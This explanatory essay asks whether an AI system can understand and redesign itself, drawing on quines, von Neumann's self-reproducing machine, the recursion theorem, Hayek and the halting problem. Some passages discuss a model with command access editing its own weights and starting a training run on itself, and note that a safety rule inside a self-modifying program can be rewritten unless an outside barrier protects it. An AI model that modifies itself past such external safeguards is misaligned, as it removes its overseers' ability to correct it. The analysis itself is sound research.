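# Can an intelligent system fully understand and modify its own architecture?

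## The question and the distinctions it needs

Researchers in artificial intelligence ask whether a system at least as capable as a human could fully understand its own workings and use that knowledge to redesign itself. The question spans computer science, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind. Much of the interest comes from the idea of recursive self-improvement, in which a system improves itself in ways that also make it better at making further improvements. If a system must understand itself to do this, any limit on its self-understanding also limits how far the process can go.

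One reason to suspect such a limit is that a modern AI system's knowledge is stored in billions of numerical connections, which were tuned by an automatic procedure rather than designed one by one by engineers. Such a system may be as opaque to itself as a brain is to its owner, who can think well without knowing what the neurons are doing.

The idea of machines that design better machines goes back at least to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, and Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He wrote that the machine's designers would first need to understand more about the brain, human thought,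 or both. Yet he also expected the machine to contain a very large artificial neural network that would learn from reward and punishment, much as a child does, so he thought its builders could leave many problems about meaning unsolved. On this account, people can build a mind without fully understanding it. Good's argument does not strictly need the machine to understand itself either, since designing a better successor is a different task from understanding oneself. He allowed that the machine might improve itself gradually, but the only method he mentioned was buying new equipment.

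A well-known sceptical saying holds that if our brains were simple enough for us to understand, we would be too simple to understand them. The earliest printed version that O'Toole (2016), in *Modern Adage*, could find is in a 1977 book by George Edgin Pugh, who credited his father, Emerson M. Pugh, and dated the remark to around 1938. Today in Science History's *Emerson M. Pugh Quotes* lists the father as a physicist. By 1980 other writers were crediting the biologist Lyall Watson. The saying is true only if a mind's power to understand must always fall short of its own complexity. It gives no reason to believe that, though the economist Friedrich Hayek had offered one in 1952. The word "we" is also ambiguous, because a brain may be too complex for its owner to understand but not for ten thousand researchers with instruments, notebooks and a century to work. Whether the saying is true also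 depends a good deal on what "understand" means.

### How a neural network works

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons, which were loosely inspired by brains. Each unit receives numbers from units in the layer before, multiplies each number by the strength of the connection it came through, adds up the results and passes on a new number. The connection strengths are the network's weights. The architecture is the fixed design that determines which components the network has, how they connect and what rules they use to compute. Most leading systems use an architecture called the transformer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that the transformer's "attention" mechanism helps the network focus on the most relevant parts of its input, such as the words that matter most to the meaning of a sentence. The running state is the set of values that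 the units hold at a given moment while the network is processing something. In ordinary use, the running state changes with every word, while the weights and architecture stay the same.

Training sets the weights. A language model, which is a neural network trained to continue text, starts with weights that produce gibberish. The training program shows it a passage, compares its guess at the next word with the word that actually came next, and works out for every weight which direction of change would have made the error smaller. It then nudges all the weights a little in those directions. The simplest version of the rule is

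θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η∇L(θₜ)

where θ stands for all the weights, L measures the error, ∇L is the slope of the error with respect to each weight, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. Take a network with a single weight of 0.5, which multiplies its input by that weight. Given the input 2 it returns 1, and suppose the right answer was 3. If L is the square of the error, it stands at 4. With η at 0.05 the rule moves the weight to 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the squared error falls to 1.44. Another step takes the weight to 1.14. At no point does anyone decide that 1.14 is a sensible value. A large model goes through the same kind of correction an enormous number of times, with billions of weights moving at once.

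Training produces useful structure that nobody designed. In a network that processes images, the early layers might learn to detect edges and simple shapes, and deeper layers might learn to combine these into faces or objects. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a research summary from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the strategies that models learn in training as arriving "inscrutable to us, the model's developers". It compares this with the position of neuroscientists, who do not know all the details of how their own brains work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described the inner workings of models as poorly understood.

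The word "architecture" in the question can mislead. People do understand a model's architecture in the strict sense. Engineers wrote it and can describe it in a few pages, and a model trained on published research can probably recite much of it. But nobody can yet describe what the weights, taken together, have come to do. To redesign itself intelligently, a system would need some understanding of that too, because the same architecture can be a translator, a chess player or useless, depending on its weights.

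A trained network is much easier to inspect and modify than a brain because its weights are stored in a file. Anyone who has the file can read every number exactly, copy it, change one number to see what happens, and restore the old version if the result is bad. None of this is possible with a brain. Hinton (2023), in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence*, called computation "mortal" when it depends on the peculiarities of one piece of analog hardware, because what the hardware has learned is lost when it fails. Another machine can acquire that knowledge only by learning to mimic the first one's outputs, which is slow. Digital models can run as thousands of identical copies, learn from different data and pool the results by averaging. But a person or program reads the file from outside the model. The model itself may not have read its weights, and reading a billion numbers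 is far from enough to know what they do.

### Five abilities inside "fully understand"

Full self-understanding could mean that a system holds a description of itself complete enough for someone to rebuild it from that alone. For a neural network, the description would include the architecture, the weights and, if the network is to resume partway through a computation, the running state. But a hard disk can store all of this without understanding it. People have a fair amount of self-knowledge without holding any comparable description of their own brains.

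Full understanding could also mean that the system can predict what it will do. Such prediction doesn't require knowing how the system works. A man who has ordered coffee every morning for twenty years can predict tomorrow's order without a description of his neurons. An engineer can find out what a model will do with a given input by running a copy of the model on it, without learning why the model does it.

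The "why" calls for a compact explanation, one with far fewer variables than the full system that still predicts the behaviour of interest. Physicists, for example, explain the pressure of a gas from its temperature and density without describing the individual molecules. This is probably the closest of the five to what people ordinarily mean by understanding. Such an explanation works by leaving out detail, so it may be impossible for it to also include every weight.

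Introspection means reporting one's own states from within. An outside observer with instruments can produce a compact explanation of a system, but introspection has to come from the system itself, without relying on observations of its own behaviour. An introspective report may disagree with the explanation. For example, Anthropic found that Claude adds two numbers by one method but describes another when asked.

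Knowing which change would help is the ability that matters most for redesign. Farmers bred better wheat for thousands of years with no knowledge of genes, so some of this ability can exist without any of the other four. It can also be missing when the others are present. A complete list of a network's weights does not show which ones limit its performance, and a correct explanation of how a network does arithmetic may not help an engineer make it better at chess.

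An argument that rules out one of these abilities does not rule out the others unless someone shows a connection between them. For example, a mind that could not hold a complete copy of itself might still find a compact explanation of its own memory or choose a change that would improve itself.

### Access, control and the system boundary

None of the five abilities includes the power to make a change. *What Does a System Modify When It Modifies Itself?* (Koch, 2026) offers a framework, meant for both people and machines, that distinguishes internal access from internal control. Internal access covers the parts of itself that a system represents, and internal control covers the parts that its own operation can alter. Both are separate from what an outsider can inspect or modify. In Koch's example, a person who receives a detailed map of every connection in their own brain does not gain the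 power to change a single synapse.

A system can also alter part of itself without representing what it is altering, which Koch calls blind modification. This is the ordinary case in machines. A modification is reflexive when the system's representation of the thing changed, or of the mechanism that changes it, helps to bring the change about. Someone who thinks through a study method, sees where it fails and adopts another has modified themselves reflexively. Having the representation is not enough, since someone may describe a bad habit in great detail without the description making any difference to the habit.

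Whether a change counts as self-modification depends on where one draws the system boundary, the line between the system and its surroundings. When a language model is trained, a program called the optimizer calculates and applies corrections to its weights. If the boundary encloses only the model, something outside the system changed the weights, so the model did not modify itself. If the boundary also encloses the optimizer, the system's own operation changed part of the system, which is blind self-modification. Every number is the same under both descriptions. Koch insists that widening the boundary changes the subject and gives the model no new power. Once the model is in use after training, its weights generally stay fixed, and a prompt that teaches it a new task changes only the running state.

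The boundary matters more as models gain access to computers. Suppose a model finds that it is bad at geometry, writes practice problems for itself and starts a training run on its own weights. By Koch's definitions, the change seems reflexive at the level of the skill, because the model's view of its own weakness led to it, but blind at the level of the weights, which the optimizer adjusted as it would in any training run. People who disagree about whether such a system understands what it is doing to itself may be looking at different levels.

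Koch also grades changes by depth. A change of running state leaves the system's organization as it was. Deeper changes alter a local rule, such as a weight, or a control rule or learning mechanism. Changes to a network's architecture belong with changes to control rules and learning mechanisms. The deepest changes alter the evaluator, the test or score that decides whether a change is kept. Depth and reflexivity vary independently, so a program could search through thousands of architectures and replace its own with the winner without representing why it won. Koch finds no uncontroversial example of a current machine that revises its own evaluator. He adds that some standard must stay fixed while any particular revision is being judged, even if that standard can be revised later.

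Koch uses these terms to state what he calls the crossed-opacities hypothesis. People can say a fair amount about their goals, plans and strategies, though they partly reconstruct these accounts, but very little about how they recognize a face or produce a grammatical sentence. In current AI systems, the detailed level is the open one. Engineers can read and alter the weights, but nobody has established that the systems themselves represent those details. Koch compares the cases roughly as follows.

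| What is in question | Internal access | Internal control | Access from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's goals and strategies | Fairly rich, partly reconstructed | Indirect and imperfect | Limited measurement |
| A person's neural mechanisms | Weak | Weak or indirect | Partial, with technical means |
| A current AI system's detailed workings | Often not established | Depends on boundary and architecture | Often high for the designer |
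| The detailed workings of a system built to use a description of itself | Potentially rich | Potentially strong | High |

The hypothesis is weaker than its name suggests. Machines would be the true reverse of people only if they represented their own low-level workings and used that representation to change them, as in the last row, and current systems do not warrant that description. Koch reports no experiments, but he says a fair test would need to measure separately what a system represents about itself, what it can change, and whether the representation has any effect on what it can change. Comparing a person's introspection with an engineer's view of a network's insides would be a mistake, because the engineer is not the network. Calling access from outside "high" is also generous if access means understanding, because developers can explain little of what they can read.

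Researchers dispute how much a self-improving system needs this kind of self-knowledge. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) argue that sustained self-improvement may require a system to recover an adequate description of the part of itself being improved, though not a copy of every weight, and to have the authority to modify that part. In their account, a system that falls short of this may still improve, but the improvement may be partial, depend on outside help or fade. They judge that current language models show only "quasi-introspection", which they present as an assessment of present architectures, not a proven result. Their argument is compatible with Koch's view that even a deep change can be blind, and it leaves open how far a system could get by blind changes alone.

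## Whether a system can contain a complete description of itself

A mind that tried to hold a complete model of itself seems to face an infinite regress. The model is part of the mind, so it would have to contain a model of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on without end. The same regress arises for a complete map of a park painted on the ground of that park. If the park is a kilometre across and the scale is 1 to 1,000, the map is a metre wide. It must include a picture of itself one millimetre wide, which must include a smaller one, and the fifth map in the series would be smaller than an atom.

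The regress rules out a literal copy. Zhang and colleagues prove that no finite text can contain an exact copy of itself along with anything else, because a text inside a longer text is shorter than the whole. But a description doesn't have to be a copy. The painter could write on the ground, "At this spot, draw the whole map again at a thousandth of the size", and that one sentence would describe every map in the series. A self-description complete enough to rebuild the system from may be shorter than the system and look nothing like it.

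### A program that prints its own text

Programmers use the name "quine", after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine, for a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file or anywhere else. Here is a short one in the language Python:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text template for the whole program under the name s. The template has a gap, marked %r, where the template itself should go, and \n stands for a line break. The double %% stands for one ordinary per cent sign, because Python would interpret a single one as the start of another gap.

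The second line, print(s % s), puts s into the gap in the template s and prints the result. Because the gap is marked %r, Python inserts the text as a programmer would type it, with quotation marks around it and the line break written as \n. The output therefore consists of "s = ", the template in quotation marks, a new line and print(s % s), where the double per cent sign has become a single one. This matches the program character for character.

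The program is 40 characters long, counting the line break, but the text it stores is only 20, too short to be a copy of the program. It produces all 40 characters by using that text twice, as a template and as the material that fills the template's gap. This avoids an infinite regress because the template only has to mark where the insertion goes, without showing what will be inserted.

Once such a program has rebuilt its own text, it can print the text, count the characters, search for a word or write out an altered version of itself. Every added instruction must appear in both the template and the working part, so the program grows at twice the usual rate, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

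The program's 40 characters do nothing without the Python interpreter, a large piece of software that carries out the instructions, and the output contains no description of the interpreter. A self-description is therefore complete only relative to a chosen system boundary. One can extend the boundary to include the interpreter, but then the template has to describe the interpreter too, and a processor that it does not describe still has to run both.

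### Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the same arrangement for physical machines in the late 1940s. He asked how a machine could build another as complicated as itself. The machines people make seem to produce only things simpler than themselves, while living things reproduce and evolve into more complex forms. He imagined a machine floating among a practically unlimited supply of loose parts that it could pick up and join. According to *From Idea to Reality*, a history of early work on self-reproducing machines, he said in 1949 that common sense should keep the parts neither too large nor too small. If a part were a nearly finished machine, reproduction would prove very little.

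Von Neumann's machine has a constructor, which builds whatever machine a coded tape describes, and a copier, which duplicates a tape without interpreting it. A controller makes the two act in the right order. The tape describes the constructor (A), the copier (B) and the controller (C), and *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* writes its contents as f(A + B + C). To reproduce, the controller has the copier duplicate the tape. The constructor then reads one of the tapes and builds a new constructor, copier and controller from loose parts. The controller attaches the other tape to the new machine and releases it.

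The tape contains no description of itself. If the constructor had to build the new tape from a blueprint, the blueprint would have to contain a blueprint of itself, and the regress would return. The copier makes such a blueprint unnecessary because it can duplicate any tape regardless of its contents. In the quine, the stored text serves as the tape and %r copies it. Living cells turned out to work similarly. A cell uses its DNA to make proteins and, before it divides, copies the DNA without interpreting it.

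Von Neumann was looking for the level of complexity at which machines could evolve. *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, a set of university lecture notes, reports that he thought self-replication alone was trivial, since crystals do it. Suppose the machine carries an extra device that the tape also describes. As Zhang and colleagues explain, a random change to that part of the tape shows up in the offspring and all of its descendants, whereas damage to the description of the constructor, copier or controller leaves the offspring unable to reproduce. Von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), which Arthur Burks edited and completed, gives the full account.

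### The recursion theorem

These constructions do not depend on any feature of Python or of tapes. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene published a general result that mathematicians call his second recursion theorem. Write φₑ for whatever the program with text e computes. Let f be any computable procedure that accepts every program text and always returns a program text. Then there is a program e for which

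φₑ = φ_f(e)

The equality means that e and f(e) give the same output for any input, though their texts may differ. So for any job one can do to a program's text, some program does that job to its own text.

The proof resembles the quine. Let d be a procedure that takes a program u and writes a new program, d(u), which runs u on u's own text and then runs the output as a program. Let v be a program that takes any text x and computes f(d(x)), and set e = d(v). By the definition of d, running e means running v on its own text, which yields f(d(v)), and then running that result. Since d(v) is e, running e is equivalent to running f(e).

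Different choices of f give different self-referring programs. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses the f that turns any text y into a program that ignores its input and prints y. The theorem then gives a program that prints its own text, called a quine. He concludes that any deterministic system capable of universal computation (able to run any program given enough time and memory) can hold a complete description of itself. Another f turns a program into a simulation of its first T steps, which gives a program that simulates its own first T steps. Zhang and colleagues report that the mathematician Nigel Cutland called this program "introspection".

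The theorem guarantees that some program has this ability and shows how to build it, but it doesn't establish whether any particular program, brain or language model has it. Svozil adds that a system with a complete description of itself is not omniscient, because some questions about what a program will do have no general method of solution. The best-known example is the halting problem. He also distinguishes having a complete theory from finding one. No general method can work out a system's rules from observations of its behaviour, so a system that starts without a description of itself may have no reliable way to recover it.

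A quine also leaves out its own running state. While it runs, the computer's memory holds the point it has reached and the half-finished output, and none of this appears in the 40 characters it prints. The tape in von Neumann's machine has the same gap. Pesavento (1995), in *von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine*, explains that the constructor builds the machine in an inactive condition and then starts it with a signal, so the tape describes a machine at rest. A similar description of a neural network would leave out its running state.

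Computers can also save a running state. When a laptop hibernates, its operating system stops the programs and writes the contents of memory to disk. The copy needs space outside that memory, because a memory in full use has no room for an uncompressed copy of itself. The copy also describes a past state. Physics further limits how exactly a system can measure its own state.

### The limited self-awareness theorem

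The regress argument reappears in *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021), where Brcic and Yampolskiy collect theorems about what AI systems cannot do and add some of their own. One of these states that every agent has internal processes it is unaware of. They define awareness of a process as observing it and having a model that predicts it, and they expect the model to be simpler than the process. They assume that the agent has limited computing resources, that every process uses at least some minimum amount of them, that information takes time to travel, and that awareness of a process can lag behind it only by a limited time.

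The proof starts from the claim that no process can be aware of itself. If one were, the awareness would be part of the process, so the process would have to be aware of that awareness too, and so on, which would take infinite resources. The proof then uses a diagram with an arrow from each process to every process it is aware of. If some process has no arrow pointing to it, the agent is unaware of that process and the theorem holds. If every process has one, some of the arrows must form loops, because the number of processes is finite. In this case the proof treats a whole connected group of processes as one large process, and applies the earlier argument to conclude that the group is unaware of itself.

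The proof therefore depends on the claim that no process can be aware of itself, and the quine gives a reason to doubt it. A quine's template covers the line that uses the template, so the quine needs no second template to describe the first. If awareness meant holding a complete description of one's own code, a two-line Python quine would be a counterexample to the claim.

Brcic and Yampolskiy mean something more demanding than a quine, which doesn't observe or predict anything. But their definition allows a model to leave things out, and such a model can include itself without growing much. The task manager on a desktop computer lists the running programs and the memory each one uses, and it lists itself among them. Its own entry is just one more line in the table, so it doesn't need to contain a smaller copy of itself.

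There is a better case for a limit on live monitoring in full detail. If the program that simulates itself takes ten real steps to simulate one, then after 1,000 steps it has simulated its first 100, and within those 100 the simulated program has simulated ten steps of its own. The nesting soon ends, so there is no infinite regress. But the program keeps falling further behind. At step 10,000 it has reached only step 1,000 of its own history, which breaks the assumption of a limited lag. A system may therefore be able to get an exact account of itself only after a delay.

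The paper labels its proof a sketch and does not claim it is rigorous. It also leaves open whether processes can be aware of one another in a loop. Even if the theorem is right, it matters little for self-redesign, because a system that is unaware of a process while the process runs could still study a recording afterwards or read the code.

### Hayek's argument from complexity

Hayek's *The Sensory Order* (1952) contains an objection that does not depend on a regress. Hayek thought that a brain explains something by building a model of it, and that modeling is an elaborate kind of classification. He argued that anything that classifies must be more complex than what it classifies. If so, nothing can explain an object as complex as itself, and the human brain can never fully explain its own operations.

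Hayek tried to prove this by counting. He measured the complexity of an object by the number of classes it belongs to, and the complexity of a classifying apparatus by the number of classes it can tell apart. Suppose objects can differ in ten yes-or-no respects. Ten answers describe any one of them completely, but an apparatus that responds differently to every possible combination needs 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different responses. With twenty respects, it needs more than a million. One of his examples was a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine must be able to respond to many. Another was a calculating machine whose highest number is 999,999,999. There are 500 million ways to reach that total by adding two numbers, and nearly as many for the total just below it, so the number of different calculations the machine can perform is too large for it to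 display.

Hayek thought that people could understand the principle on which the brain works but never all of its detail. Most people who understand clockwork know how it can turn a pair of hands at a constant speed, but this doesn't let them predict exactly how fast a particular clock will run before anyone has built it. Similarly, physicists may know everything about how waves form without ever being able to predict the shape of one wave at one place on the ocean. Hayek regarded the difference between explaining the principle and explaining the detail as one of degree, and he thought that science could keep pushing back the practical limits in cases like the wave. For the brain, he claimed that the limit was absolute.

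Lewis's *Ontology and the History of Economic Thought* says that Hayek used a version of this argument in 1943 against psychologists and philosophers who wanted to replace all talk of beliefs and purposes with physical descriptions. If a brain cannot give a full physical account of itself, the study of human action has to keep referring to beliefs and purposes. *Beyond Complexity* (Cheung, 2011) notes that commentators also use the argument to support Hayek's social philosophy.

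The proof compares two different things, the description of a single object and the range of an apparatus that can handle every object of that kind. A machine needs many responses to sort all possible lengths, but not to represent one length. A system describing itself likewise has only one object to describe, so it doesn't need a separate response for every system it might have been. Hayek could reply that an explanation must also cover how the parts would behave in other situations, which he did require. But a program's text already meets much of that requirement, because anyone can run it on inputs it has never received.

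Universal computation provides a more direct reply. A universal machine is a fixed machine that can imitate any other from a description of it, even one far more complex than itself. Given enough storage and a very long time, a home computer from the 1980s could in principle work through everything a modern processor does. It would keep the description and the intermediate results in storage and handle a few numbers at a time. So a simpler machine can predict a more complex one in full detail, which Hayek's principle seems to rule out.

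This reply works only if the simple machine has outside memory. Hayek's claim was about what people could explain "by means of the same brain", and a brain with a warehouse of paper is a larger system than a brain alone. Someone who carries out a simulation by hand also doesn't have to understand what is being simulated. The reply therefore refutes the claim that a simpler system cannot describe or predict a more complex one. It leaves open the more modest claim that one mind cannot grasp all the detail of its own workings at once, which is probably true of people.

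But grasping everything at once is seldom necessary. People can build an airliner even though no engineer holds the whole design in mind, because different people understand different parts and how they fit together. *Science and The Sensory Order* (2010) extends Hayek's theory from the brain to science, and treats scientific knowledge as more than the sum of what individual scientists contribute. Hayek's principle also seems to allow a community to explain a single brain, since a thousand brains working together are more complex than one of them. The principle would only prevent the community from fully explaining itself.

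Being more complex than a system is also not enough to understand it. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, against roughly 86 billion in a human brain. Biologists had mapped nearly all the connections between the worm's neurons by the 1980s, but the map has not allowed anyone to work out all of its behaviour. The map does not show how strongly each connection acts or whether it excites or inhibits the next neuron, and it leaves out chemical signals that pass between neurons with no direct connection. Since the human brain is far more complex than the worm's, the difficulty must lie in missing measurements and explanations. Researchers still lack explanations for language models, even though the measurements are complete.

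### What a system needs in order to rewrite itself

In their July 2026 paper, Zhang and colleagues build on Kleene and von Neumann to ask what a program needs to be able to change any part of itself. They define a program with a working body and a description of that body. A core inside the body can rebuild the program's full text, simulate it for a limited number of steps, score the result and write a changed version. The rest of the body holds settings and spare storage.

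Their completeness theorem is that a finite series of changes can turn any program of this kind into any program text whatever, with every stage before the last still a working self-modifying program. The core looks like the hardest part to change, since it has to do the changing, but it can be replaced in three steps. The program stores a new core in its spare space, switches its starting point so that the new core runs next, and then overwrites the old one. Some phones update their operating systems in much the same way, by installing the new version alongside the old and restarting into it.

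The theorem means less in practice than it seems to. In the proof, the program steps through all possible texts in order of length, accepting every change until it reaches the target. Even for a target only 100 bits long, this could take about 2.5 × 10³⁰ changes. A program that already had the target text could install it in one step, so the hard part is knowing what to install, and the theorem doesn't show how to work that out. The paper concludes that a safety rule written inside such a program can be changed like everything else in it, so only a barrier outside the program can make the rule permanent.

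In a companion theorem that runs in the other direction, Zhang and colleagues conclude that complete self-modification requires a reflective structure. The theorem concerns a finite program that can write any content at any place in itself, computes its own changes, and receives no part of its own text from outside, a condition they call self-containment. To make an empty change, such a program must produce its whole text unaltered, so it must be able to generate a complete description of itself. It cannot contain a literal copy, so it must hold a description together with some part that expands it, as a quine does. The argument suits the process they model, in which a program makes each change by writing out a new version in full. A program that overwrites one number in its own memory does not have to produce the rest of itself.

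A program can also easily get its own description from outside itself. One line of Python can open the program's own file and print it. People who write quines for fun count this as cheating, but it is enough for someone who wants to modify the program. Zhang and colleagues accept that a system needs no reflective structure if its surroundings supply its code, as when an operator feeds a model its own weights, but they regard such a system as still dependent on outside help. How much this matters depends on where the system's boundary is drawn. Suppose the system includes a running model, the file that stores its weights and code, the program that loads the file and an ordinary copy command. The loader reads the file to build a running model, and the copy command duplicates the file without interpreting it. The loader, copy command and file then play the roles of von Neumann's constructor,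 copier and tape, and the help comes from inside the system.

The paper also proposes the introspection threshold conjecture. In its formal version, a system can sustain recursive self-modification only if it starts with the self-simulating design described above. This makes precise the paper's concern that improvement may fade in a system without an adequate description of itself. Von Neumann's idea of a critical size, below which machines can only build machines simpler than themselves, inspired the conjecture. The paper's theorems do not prove it, and the formal version does not guarantee that performance will improve.

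Von Neumann's machine is an awkward precedent for the claim that lasting improvement needs introspection. The machine copies its own description, but it contains nothing that simulates or evaluates the machine. Random changes to this description and selection among the offspring are enough for its descendants to become more complex. Evolution produced brains from bacteria without any organism simulating itself. Zhang and colleagues place undirected change below their threshold because the system does not compute it. That follows from their definitions, but it does not explain why lasting improvement should need introspection.

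They also consider present systems and name size as one obstacle. They describe a language model's weights as orders of magnitude larger than its context window, which is the amount of text it can take in at once. A fairly small model, for example, has 8 billion weights, which take up 16 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Models read text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and several leading models accept about a million tokens at a time. A 16-bit number can take 65,536 values, and many models have a vocabulary larger than that, so at best one token could stand for one weight. The weights would then fill 8,000 context windows, and a model writing 100 tokens a second would need about two and a half years to write out its own weights. Compressing each weight to 4 bits, as engineers often do to save memory, would still leave enough data to fill 2,000 windows.

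Many AI products are agents, in which ordinary code around the model gives it tasks, stores its notes and runs its tools. This code may be only a few thousand lines long and fit easily into one context window. The recursion theorem applies directly to the code but is harder to apply to the weights. Zhang and colleagues mention neural quines, which are networks that reproduce their own weights, but warn that the copies are approximate and that errors may grow if each copy is made from the last.

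A model that can run commands can inspect and change its weights without reading them as text or reproducing them from memory. It can have another program load one layer from the file, compare two versions or change a single number, and read only the results. The slow home computer worked the same way, with a small working memory and a large store outside it. This would give the model the same access to its weights as its developers have.

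## What a system cannot predict about its own behaviour

A system with access to its own complete code may still be unable to predict what it will do. For example, one simple procedure halves a whole number if it is even, or triples it and adds one if it is odd, and repeats until the number is 1. Starting from 26, this takes ten steps. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. This difference is not apparent from the rule, and the obvious way to find it is to carry out the steps. Although the rule is simple, mathematicians tried for decades without establishing whether every starting number reaches 1.

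### The halting problem

In the 1930s the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no single procedure can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. This is the halting problem. To see why it has no general solution, suppose someone has written a procedure called halts, which takes the text of any program and an input, and always gives the right answer in a finite time. A programmer could then write this:

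```
def contrary(text):
    if halts(text, text):
        while True:
            pass
```

The program contrary takes the text of another program and uses halts to check whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. If halts returns yes, contrary loops forever; otherwise it stops.

Suppose we run contrary on its own text. If halts predicts that contrary will stop, contrary runs forever, and if halts predicts that contrary will run forever, contrary stops. Either prediction is wrong, so no procedure can do what halts is supposed to do. The recursion theorem lets a program like contrary work out its own text, so nobody has to supply it.

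The proof produces a program that the predictor inside it cannot predict correctly, though a different predictor may. Suppose a more cautious version of halts never gives a wrong answer but sometimes gives none. It cannot give an answer about contrary, so contrary waits forever. Anyone who follows this reasoning knows that contrary never stops, although the cautious predictor cannot report it. But if they turned their reasoning into a program for judging all programs, someone could write a new version of contrary that the judging program could not judge correctly.

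Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applies this result to anything that makes decisions by a process a computer could simulate, including a dog deciding whether to fight or flee. No predictor is always right about every decision maker, though one may always be right about some and sometimes right about all. No general method can identify in advance which decisions are predictable. If some mistakes are acceptable, better methods can reduce the failure rate, but not to zero.

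### Rice's theorem

In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended the result from whether a program stops to almost everything a program does. Rice's theorem rules out a general method for determining whether any given program has a property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever printing the word "fire".

The proof turns the halting problem into a question about the property. Suppose a checker could tell whether any program ever prints "fire". To find out whether another program stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs the old one with its printing switched off and then prints "fire". The new program prints "fire" only if the old one stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem.

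The theorem covers many questions that matter to a system considering a change to itself, such as whether a new version would always give the same answers as the old one, or whether it would ever issue a certain command. It does not cover questions about a program's text, such as how long it is or whether it contains a particular instruction. It also does not cover what a program does in its first thousand steps, because anyone can find that out by running it that far.

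Brcic and Yampolskiy consider Rice's theorem an ideal tool for proving limits on what anyone can deduce about AI, and they conclude that results of this kind rule out 100 per cent guarantees of security. They are right that no single method can give such a guarantee for every possible program. Their conclusion is too strong if it means that nobody can be certain about any program, since a program that prints "hello" and stops is fully predictable. A checker that can answer "don't know" can also be right about every program it approves, although it will fail to approve some harmless ones.

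These theorems limit anyone who uses a fixed procedure to predict what programs will do, so they constrain a system's engineers as much as the system itself.

### Running a copy

Turing's proof concerns programs that can run for any length of time and use any amount of memory. A neural network in ordinary use is much more limited. A language model does a bounded amount of arithmetic for each token it produces, and the operator usually caps the number of tokens, which guarantees that it stops. To find out what it will do with a given input, one can run a copy with the same weights, input and random numbers, and read the output. Small differences in how the hardware orders its arithmetic may occasionally change a word, but engineers can remove these differences if they accept a slower model.

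This method deals with one input at a time. A model with a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens has more than 10⁴⁸¹ possible prompts of just 100 tokens. Running the model on all of them would in principle give a complete account of its behaviour, but no one could ever test more than a tiny share.

The bound is also looser for an agent, which may work for days and store notes in files that keep growing. A deadline restores the bound. In Lloyd's treatment, no answer by the deadline counts as "no", so if the dog has not fled by then, it fights. Anyone can then work out the decision by simulating the process up to the deadline. Even without a deadline, a machine with a fixed amount of memory must either stop or return to an earlier state, and a larger machine could detect the repeat. But this could take impossibly long, since 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable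 universe.

### How long a prediction takes

A correct prediction is of little use if it arrives after the event. Lloyd uses a theorem by the computer scientists Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns to show that this will sometimes happen. Imagine a list of every decision maker that answers yes or no within some time limit, and a numbered list of problems for them. Their answers fill an endless table, which might begin like this:

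| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision maker 1 | **yes** | no | no |
| Decision maker 2 | yes | **no** | yes |
| Decision maker 3 | no | no | **yes** |
| The contrarian | no | yes | no |

Suppose a predictor could work out any entry within the same time limit. The contrarian in the bottom row could then use it to find the answer in bold for each problem and give the opposite. Reversing an answer takes almost no time, so the contrarian would also meet the limit and should appear in the list. But it cannot be decision maker 1, because they disagree about problem 1, or decision maker 2, because they disagree about problem 2, and the same goes for every other row. So no such predictor exists, and any general method of prediction must sometimes take longer than the decision. However, Hartmanis and Stearns showed that a computer could work out the contrarian's answers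 in roughly the square of the time allowed, so a limit of 1,000 steps might become a million.

Lloyd's proof shows that every general method of predicting decisions is slow for some of them, but many others could still be predicted quickly and accurately. The proof therefore doesn't fully support his conclusion that it is "less efficient to simulate yourself than it is simply to be yourself". His own paper describes one such predictable decision. For years he and his wife had lunch at a restaurant in Santa Fe, where he would study the menu at length and feel that anything was possible, but she knew all along that he would order the chile rellenos.

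The theorem also measures time in computation steps rather than seconds, so an outside observer with a faster computer can still finish a full simulation before the system reaches its decision. A system that simulates itself in full on its own hardware cannot do this, which is a real disadvantage of self-prediction. It can avoid this disadvantage only by finding a shortcut or using other hardware.

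Astronomers can predict the orbit of a gas planet without following its molecules, but nobody knows how often such shortcuts exist for something like a mind. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to learn its outcome is, in effect, to go through it, and he suspects that brains are irreducible in this sense. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, make the stronger conjecture that any computer reproducing the outputs of a typical process, however slowly, must contain an image of that process's steps. In their example, a cook makes an omelette with maple syrup because he is thinking of his late Canadian wife, and a simulation that correctly predicted the omelette would normally need something that corresponded to that thought. If the conjecture is true, a system that predicted itself exactly would have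 to run a second version of itself.

They have not proved the conjecture. In *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*, Fink doubts that human deliberation is usually the shortest route to its own result, given how imperfect most human capacities are. For less exact questions, such as whether the cook will make breakfast at all, a shortcut surely exists.

### Predictions that reach the system they describe

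When a system predicts its own behaviour, the prediction is an event inside that system and may change what it does next, whereas a forecast of rain does not change the weather. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that for reasons like this no physical machine can fully predict its own future states. His case doesn't depend on quantum physics and would hold in an entirely Newtonian world, according to a review of his later book *The Open Universe* in the London Review of Books.

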